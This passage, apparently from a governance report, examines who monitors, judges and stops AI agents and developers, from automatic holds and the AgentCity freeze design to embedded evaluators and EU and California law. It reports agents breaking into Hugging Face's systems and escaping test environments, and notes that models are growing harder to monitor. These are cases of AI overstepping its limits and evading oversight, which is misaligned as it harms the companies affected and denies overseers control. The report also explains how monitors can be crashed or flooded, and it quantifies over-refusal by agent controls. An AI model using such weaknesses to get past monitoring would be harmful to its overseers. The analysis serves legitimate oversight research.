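| 14:28 | She has read the command and telephoned the engineer, who says he never wanted real records. She confirms the hold until 14:00 on Tuesday, because she still needs the network provider's record to find out whether the file left the company. |
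| Tuesday, 10:00 | The record shows no transfer. She rules that the copying broke the company's rule, and orders the deletion of the copy and the thirty-day restriction. |
| 10:15 | The access administrator checks the order and carries it out, and the hold ends. |

If the engineer had produced the ticket that authorised the use of real records, the reviewer would have released the hold at 14:28. The mistaken hold would have blocked access to one table for 26 minutes, and the agent's record would show no violation.

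The hold came one second after the copying. If a single command had both copied the table and sent it out, a monitor that scores commands as they run would have been too late to stop it. The gate therefore has to wait for the score before it lets through any command that can reach outside the company.

The hardest case is when no reviewer answers. The gate might alert a second reviewer at 16:02, but if she is also away, the time limit expires at 18:02 without a decision.

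### Failing closed and failing open

A control *fails closed* if it blocks actions when part of it breaks or nobody responds, and *fails open* if it lets them through. A bank vault that loses power should stay locked, but an electrically locked fire exit should unlock.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that computer systems refuse access by default. Users soon report being wrongly refused, whereas wrongly granted access may go unnoticed for years. This argument is weaker for agents, which may not report being blocked. Refusal can also be the more dangerous error. If an agent orders blood for a hospital, a monitor that crashes overnight and blocks every order could do more harm than the violations it was meant to prevent.

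If a control fails open, attackers can crash the monitor or flood the reviewers and then act freely. If it fails closed, the same attack shuts the business down.

A company can avoid some of this dilemma if the suspicious, irreversible action fails closed and the agent's other work fails open. When the hold expires at 18:02, the gate could delete the unapproved copy and restore the agent's ordinary access. Deleting the copy loses no data because the original is still in the database. If the agent copies the table again at midnight, the gate starts a new hold.

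This approach needs a rule against renewing a hold on the same facts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission may suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days without a hearing. In 1975 and 1976, it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin for about a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Commission could not extend a suspension this way on the same set of circumstances. A company's rule could require a new act or new evidence for each new hold.

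### Automatic freezes and human judges in AgentCity

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a more elaborate version of automatic stops for agents with different owners that work together on the open internet. The agents vote on the rules of their joint projects, and software turns these rules into programs on a public blockchain. Other software does the work within the rules, and people adjudicate.

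A component called the Guardian can freeze an agent without prior approval. It does so if the agent calls tools more than 40 times on one task, if the task generates more than 120 messages, or if the agent's output differs too much from its recent work. For the last test, the software converts each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with the agent's previous 20 tasks. The Guardian freezes the agent if the distance exceeds two standard deviations and two scoring models from different companies agree. This test detects unusual conduct, which may be legitimate.

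A blockchain can take several seconds to confirm a freeze, so the design also includes a local program that halts the agent at once. The system then saves what the agent was working on, including its recent reasoning, tool calls and messages, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later tampering. The people who review the case can then examine the agent's state at the moment it stopped.

Only a panel of human adjudicators can release a frozen task. The panel can declare a false alarm and let the task restart without a penalty, or clarify the instructions and slightly lower the agent's reputation. It can also reassign the task and confiscate part of the first agent's deposit, or end the whole project. The design records which tasks depend on which, so other branches of a project can continue while one task waits for a person's approval.

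Some of the checks fail closed. Before a task starts, the system verifies that the program about to run is the one the agents approved. If no answer arrives within two seconds, the system treats that as a mismatch and blocks the task. Work that needs a person's approval goes to a backup group if the first reviewers don't respond, and fails if the backup group doesn't respond either.

The paper's list of state changes includes no such deadline for a frozen task. The freeze is automatic and reversible, but it lasts until the panel acts, so a neglectful panel could make it permanent without deciding anything.

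The design also lets suspicions add up before anyone has judged them. Three freezes within 20 minutes stop the entire project, and every freeze counts unless the panel has already classified it as a false alarm. Ruan and Zhang recognise that an attacker could shut a project down by provoking three harmless anomalies. They propose raising the limit to as many as six for agents with good reputations, and doubling the 20-minute window after each emergency stop. The second measure seems counterproductive, because a longer window can include more freezes, which makes the next emergency stop easier to trigger.

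These mechanisms remain largely untested. When the paper appeared, its main experiments were still in progress, and the only completed pilots used five agents and simulated contracts. The fast local halt was only planned. Even the full experiments would replace the human adjudicators with fixed decision rules, so the results could not show how long people take to decide or how often they confirm a freeze without reading the file.

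The expected rate of false freezes is also an assumption. A limit of two standard deviations would wrongly flag 2.28% of normal outputs if the distances followed a bell curve, which the researchers have not yet checked. If the Guardian tested each task at eight steps and its errors were independent, it would freeze about 17% of harmless tasks at least once. The second scoring model should lower this figure, but the size of the reduction depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

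### What stopping costs

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) found that a system with separate planning, approval, execution and audit roles refused 11.1% of harmless tasks in its deployed configuration.

The disruption from a mistaken hold depends heavily on how fast reviewers can release it. In the earlier example, the local monitor and the domain model together produced 109 alarms a day, about 100 of them false. Suppose the possible harm is great enough for every alarm to justify a hold. Suppose also that alarms arrive at random around the clock and that one reviewer is always on duty and spends ten minutes on each. By a standard queueing formula, a case waits about 16 minutes on average before the reviewer opens it. Including review time, the false alarms hold up about 43 hours of harmless work a day, spread over all the company's agents.

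Queues grow much faster than the number of alarms. At 140 alarms a day, an increase of less than 30%, the average wait rises from 16 minutes to almost three hours. At 144 or more, alarms arrive at least as fast as the reviewer can deal with them, and the backlog has no stable size. Many holds would then lapse before she opened the file. Managers who see this will be tempted to lengthen the time limit or urge her to confirm holds more quickly. Either change would turn the monitor's first estimate into the decision, as happened with the fraud findings in Michigan.

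Checking every irreversible action in advance would avoid having to decide which ones look suspicious. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, proposes independent verification before any such action. If only 1% of the million daily actions were irreversible and a person spent ten minutes on each, the company would need about 200 full-time reviewers. Software could do most of the checking, but it would have the same problems with false alarms and shared errors as any other monitor. Human approval in advance is therefore practical only for a short list of rare, serious actions, such as deleting a production database.

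Holds can also become permanent through neglect. A person whose bank account is frozen can usually complain until somebody deals with it, but an agent that loses access to a table may work around the gap, and the engineer who set the task may never learn why the results got worse. Automatic expiry therefore matters more for holds on agents than for holds on people.

A company can detect neglect by recording how each hold ends. If reviewers release most holds, the trigger is probably too broad. If many holds lapse unread, the company has too few reviewers or too many alarms. If reviewers confirm nearly all holds within seconds, they have probably stopped reading the files.

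## Who holds the three functions at AI developers and their outside evaluators?

While the data protection reviewer had to decide about one agent and one table, the executives of an AI developer decide about whole models, including whether to continue training one, release it or withdraw it after an incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that assigns these decisions, and since September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to admit outside evaluators. So far these evaluators have taken over part of the diagnosis, while the companies have kept nearly all of the adjudication and enforcement.

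### Safety frameworks at three developers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

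OpenAI's staff test the models, and a committee of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides and can accept any remaining risk. In 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that the group's leaders serve one-year terms (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). Rotation makes it harder for one person to grow comfortable in the job, but each leader still works for the executives the group advises.

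The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board became an independent oversight committee in September 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. It can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Of the powers in the three frameworks, this comes closest to enforcement by someone other than management. But the committee depends on others to tell it what a model can do, so its real authority may be much smaller than its formal authority.

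Since 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has given the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board kept informed. Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer, so one of the people judging the risks helped lead the research that created them. Version 3 of the policy, in force since February 2026, requires regular Risk Reports on the company's models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in advanced models, has reviewed several of these reports.

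Version 3 also dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Like an entry in a public manifest of sanctions, the old pledge set the response before anyone knew which model would trigger it. Without it, executives have to decide whether to pause when pausing would hurt the company most.

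Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. If a model reaches one, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The February 2025 version names three councils that might do this. Co-founder Shane Legg led one, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired another.

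| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who diagnoses | Testing teams, with a review by the Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the Risk Reports; METR reviews some of them | Staff who test models against the capability levels |
| Who decides | The chief executive or his delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A council within Google or Google DeepMind |
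| Who can stop a model | The same leadership; the board's safety committee can delay a release | The same two executives; the board, mainly through its power over the chief executive | Google's management |
| Do the same executives hold two functions? | Yes, leadership decides and enforces | Yes, both executives decide and enforce | Yes, senior managers sit on the councils that judge the company's models |

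The roles at OpenAI date from April 2025, and the wording on Google's councils is slightly older. Both predate the incidents of 2026, so either company may have reassigned some of these powers since then.

### Three lines and an internal auditor

Banks and insurers use the Institute of Internal Auditors' three-lines model as a standard way to divide such roles. The first line is the managers who run the business and are responsible for its risks. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge those managers. The third line is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board instead of to the managers they examine.

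Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied the three lines of defense model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022). Research and product teams would be the first line. In a 2023 paper, he argued that the developers of the most advanced models also need an internal audit function. It could find risk controls that are documented but not carried out, give directors a more accurate account of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He presented internal audit as an established practice that developers should adopt before inventing new ones, though it might not be sufficient.

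Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does second-line work, and Anthropic's 2024 policy provided for anonymous reports of non-compliance and a roughly annual outside review of whether the company had followed its own procedures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to assign responsibility for owning risks, monitoring them and assuring the board about them. The three companies' frameworks still give no central role to an internal auditor who can report on the chief executive's decisions directly to the board.

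Banks had internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis, so the three-lines model does not guarantee effective oversight. In a 2015 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, Arndorfer and Minto blamed weaknesses such as risk staff who lacked independence and auditors who lacked the necessary skills. They proposed treating external auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line that works closely with the other three. Outside evaluators could play a similar role at an AI developer, though they don't have a supervisor's powers.

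### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI investigated the incident itself and let two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records, as KJZZ reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR took no payment for the work, according to CNBC (2026).

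Two people from METR and one from Redwood first had two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days, or at most 18 working days between the three of them, as Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Investigators who rely on models to read other models' records may also miss whatever both tend to overlook.

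The outside team could publish its findings, but it had no authority to decide whether OpenAI had broken a rule or to order a remedy. OpenAI judged for itself what the findings meant for its training and safeguards, and only OpenAI could change either immediately.

California, which has legal power over OpenAI, sued the company in November. Attorney general Rob Bonta described the incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta is the accuser and a court will decide the case, so the functions are properly separate. But the process is slow. The suit came four months after the break-in, and a judgment will take longer.

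### From a pledge to a contract

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. These are members of an outside organisation who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and records. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow. Both companies later promised, in a voluntary accord at the White House, to use outside auditors or evaluators.

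Agreeing on terms was harder. Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, as Reuters recalled in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. To judge the risk, an evaluator may need the information that a developer most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model.

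On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six employees' work. Evaluators normally have no access to the models' architecture because they may also work for competitors.

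Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

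OpenAI named four assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

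Transluce published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so they can be compared with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access |
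| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Disputes | METR can object to redactions in public | Transluce can disclose refusals and appeal to the board's safety committee |
| Payment | None | None, but OpenAI covers the computing costs |

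Altman had promised access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce states that it does not have this. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious limit, since a developer's most capable models may be unreleased.

The other contracts have attracted similar complaints. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. Assessors approached by anyone else must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees share their worries. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to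 deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four organisations credible and their investigations valuable, but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems fair. The developers' fear of leaks also has some basis, because METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models in the first and probed its infrastructure in the second, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

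None of the reported terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Transluce comes closest, because the board's safety committee, which can delay a release, will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, including those on internal models. These findings can reach the committee without first passing through management. METR has more access at Anthropic and more freedom to publish, but the reported terms include no equivalent route to Anthropic's board.

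### A threshold that may have been crossed

METR had begun a separate project at Anthropic earlier in the year, and its results are an example of an evaluator disagreeing with a developer. Anthropic's policy treats it as a warning sign if AI sharply accelerates AI research. The company's August 2026 Risk Report covered the models it had on 15 July. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

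METR also estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. It had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. It concluded that the public version of the Risk Report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

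Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

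His second reason is respectable, since publishing a method for faster progress could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But withholding it also serves the company's commercial interest, and an outsider cannot tell how much each consideration influenced the decision. METR is allowed to say what kinds of evidence Anthropic removed, which partly makes up for the removal because readers can see where the argument depends on METR's word. That reliance also makes METR's independence more important.

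Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further than the review. She read the report and the policy to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy. So METR supplied a finding, and Anthropic will interpret the threshold it wrote, decide whether its own models crossed it and choose the response. If Cotra and McCandlish still disagree, neither the policy nor METR's contract provides for anyone to settle the question.

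### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who can tell them where to look. On 8 October 2026, three OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that they had been dismissed the week before. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added (*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that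 he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that remaining employees would conclude that raising concerns could get them fired.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account the next day. They said an internal investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. The leaders also said that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising them, and that the company was finalising its contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express printed the statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

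Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider decide between these accounts. An employee can both leak secrets and be an inconvenient critic, and a company with a sound reason to dismiss someone may still choose not to discuss it. The procedure is easier to judge than the facts. OpenAI investigated the researchers, decided that they had broken its rules and removed them. Most employers handle misconduct this way, but the alleged misconduct here involved talking to people who were evaluating OpenAI. An outside decision-maker would have protected both the researchers and the credibility of OpenAI's explanation.

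The dismissals could also affect what evaluators learn, whichever account is true. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. He is an interested party, so this is weak evidence of how common the fear is. Still, an employee who remembers the October dismissals and isn't on Apollo's list of approved contacts has an obvious reason to stay quiet. Pilots hesitated to report for much the same reason before NASA took over collecting their reports.

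### Money, time and familiarity

The usual worry about outside auditors is that they depend on fees from the companies they examine. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture involves a little of this dependence. Anthropic pays for the evaluators, who come from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its products to other firms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that neither company's press release addressed the conflict.

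METR avoids fees and relies on donations. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. It still has other ties to the developers, which it discloses. The developers give it free use of their models and early access to unreleased ones, some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of the developers' staff. The field is so small that evaluators who know nobody at a developer may also know too little about the work.

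Money may matter less than a developer's power to refuse access. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test it and then provided four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, evaluators often need 20 or more. Even an unpaid evaluator who complains too loudly could get less time, or none, to test the next model.

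Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Anthropic has also said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The proposed fund would address the problem of developers paying their own assessors and choosing friendly ones. It would not give assessors a right of access unless companies had to admit whomever the fund selected.

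### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks all year because a bank understands its own risks better than an outsider can. It admits that the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell says the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, while six people will struggle just to keep up with the documents.

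Larger teams miss problems too. A US Senate inquiry found in 2013 that about 65 federal examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase when its London traders lost more than $6 billion. The bank had told the examiners little about the traders' growing portfolio, and the examiners had not followed up on reports that it was exceeding its risk limits.

Long contact can also make examiners sympathetic to the bank. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were too eager for consensus. One person he interviewed said they had seen "capture" set in within three weeks. In 2011 the New York Fed placed an examiner, Carmen Segarra, at Goldman Sachs, and it fired her seven months later. She claimed that her superiors had pressed her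 to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied that it fired her over the finding. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was true.

These cases show that capture is possible, but not whether close supervision does more good than harm. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied what happened when regulators closed local field offices. Compared with similar banks, those that lost their nearby supervisors paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail. Any capture of local supervisors therefore mattered less than the discipline they provided. The study supports embedding only indirectly, because it concerns supervisors based near banks rather than inside them.

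The choice of examiner also matters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared state and federal examiners who were scheduled to take turns at the same American banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of a job at a bank, and attributed the gap mainly to the weight state examiners gave the local economy. An examiner can be too lenient without any corrupt motive, and alternating examiners made that leniency visible. OpenAI has four assessors, but they mostly study different things, so a lenient one would be hard to notice. Having two organisations assess the same model in turn would be a better test for leniency.

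Bank examiners also have powers that METR lacks. A bank can't choose its examiners or keep records from them, and their agency can order the bank to stop a practice or remove its executives. National banks pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees, so the regulator doesn't lose its income over an unwelcome report. A bank may still have some choice of regulator, since Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved its bank to a different federal regulator in 2007.

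Unlike bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are confidential by law, METR can tell the public that a developer may have crossed its own threshold. This advantage may matter a good deal while Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic invited METR in, and no reported term obliges Anthropic to renew the invitation.

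## How do current laws divide the three functions?

Where a law allows it, public officials can demand documents from a company or order a recall, which an outside evaluator working there by invitation cannot do. The European Union has given one institution nearly all of these powers over the most general AI models. American states have written rules for developers and auditors but mostly leave penalties to attorneys general and courts. The US federal government relies on a voluntary agreement.

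### From an alert to a fine in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. Under Article 88, only the European Commission may enforce these rules, and its AI Office does most of the enforcement work. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

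| Step | Article | Who acts | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | A scientific panel warns the AI Office about a model | Diagnosis |
| Request for information | 91 | The Commission asks the provider for documents and answers | Diagnosis |
| Evaluation | 92 | The AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints, test the model | Diagnosis |
| Measures | 93 | The Commission tells the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Adjudication and enforcement |
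| Fine | 101 | The Commission fines the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Adjudication and enforcement |
| Review | 101 and the EU treaties | The EU Court of Justice hears the provider's challenge | Adjudication |

Suppose the panel suspects that a new model can break into the control systems of power grids. It sends the AI Office an alert with its reasons. The Commission then decides whether to investigate. It can ask the provider for test results and, if these are not enough, run its own tests on the model, with access to the source code if necessary. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, it can require new safeguards or take the model off the European market.

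Before requiring anything, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers good enough commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This process resembles the lower levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Article 94 gives providers similar procedural rights against other measures.

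The Commission investigates, decides and fines, much as the heads of an American agency may. The Act separates these functions mainly at the start of the process, through the panel, and at the end, through the Court.

The panel has 60 experts, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). They must be independent of AI providers, but the Commission selects them. They can bring the Commission unsolicited evidence, which makes a problem harder to ignore, but they can't force it to open a case and have no vote on the outcome.

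The Court has more power but acts later. It can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a competition authority could both investigate and fine a company, because a court could then review the whole decision. The Commission has enforced EU competition law in this way for decades. It fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, but a lower EU court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice confirmed the annulment in 2024.

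Intel was still selling processors fifteen years later, but an AI model is out of date within a year or two. A provider that is wrongly excluded from the European market could therefore win its case and still lose most of what the model was worth. The provider has to obey an order while the Court considers the case, unless the Court suspends the order. The Court can substitute its own judgement only on fines, so it can annul an order to withdraw a model but can't replace it with a milder one.

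### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the Office asked developers, whom the Commission has not named, about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", but a provider that gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

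On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from their test environments. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

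The Act requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both done so, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, even an honest company's reports will be incomplete.

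In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows its requests with evaluations and, where justified, fines and withdrawals. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests.

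As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation, a withdrawal or a fine under these rules. After four months it is too soon to call the Commission timid, especially as providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. But it has so far used only its powers of diagnosis, so nobody knows how it will judge AI developers.

### More hands for high-risk systems

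The Act divides the work among more organisations for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The provider usually does the first check. Under Article 43, the provider of a recruitment tool can assess its own product against the Act and put it on sale. Some biometric systems and many regulated products must also pass an examination by a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has approved. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, but the body can refuse or later withdraw a certificate.

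Once the system is on sale, a national market surveillance authority takes over. If the authority suspects a risk, it can evaluate the system under Article 79 and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. Other countries and the Commission can object to the order, and the Commission then decides whether it was justified. Each country chooses whether its courts or its authorities impose fines.

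The rules for recruitment tools involve more participants than the rules for general-purpose models, and in some ways they separate the three functions better. A single official in Brussels can't take a recruitment tool off the market in every country. Within one country, though, the same authority may investigate, decide and order the recall, and for most recruitment tools nobody outside the company has to check the tool before it is used on applicants.

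A notified body can also miss what its client hides. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, but had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

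These high-risk rules are not yet in force. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices and lifts (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

One recent rule gives people outside government a bigger role. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Anyone can complain to the national authorities or the AI Office, or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A victim can therefore take her case to a judge without first persuading a regulator to pursue it.

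### American states write rules for auditors

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53 from 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the attorney general enforces the penalties. An American attorney general has to convince a court before a company pays anything, whereas the Commission imposes the fine itself and the company has to go to court to overturn it.

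In September 2026 California added two laws about who may check AI developers. SB 813 creates a category of approved auditor, the independent verification organisation, and AB 1405 sets up a register for AI auditors generally. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the public "cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, so developers can still rely on their own assessments.

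Under the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency approves the verification organisations and can suspend or remove them, for example over a conflict of interest. The developer chooses the organisation and may pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each organisation must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but only on its methods, governance and funding. The law doesn't require it to tell the state that a particular model failed.

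Under an early version of the bill, a certificate from a private body would have protected a developer from civil claims for harm its model caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The certifier would in effect have decided the lawsuit before any harm occurred. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case, so the court still decides it.

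AB 1405 regulates the auditors' own conduct, and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes its main rules. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take a job in which a financial interest would probably impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, was responsible at the company for the matter being audited. The agency can investigate a suspected breach, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. From 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California law must be registered.

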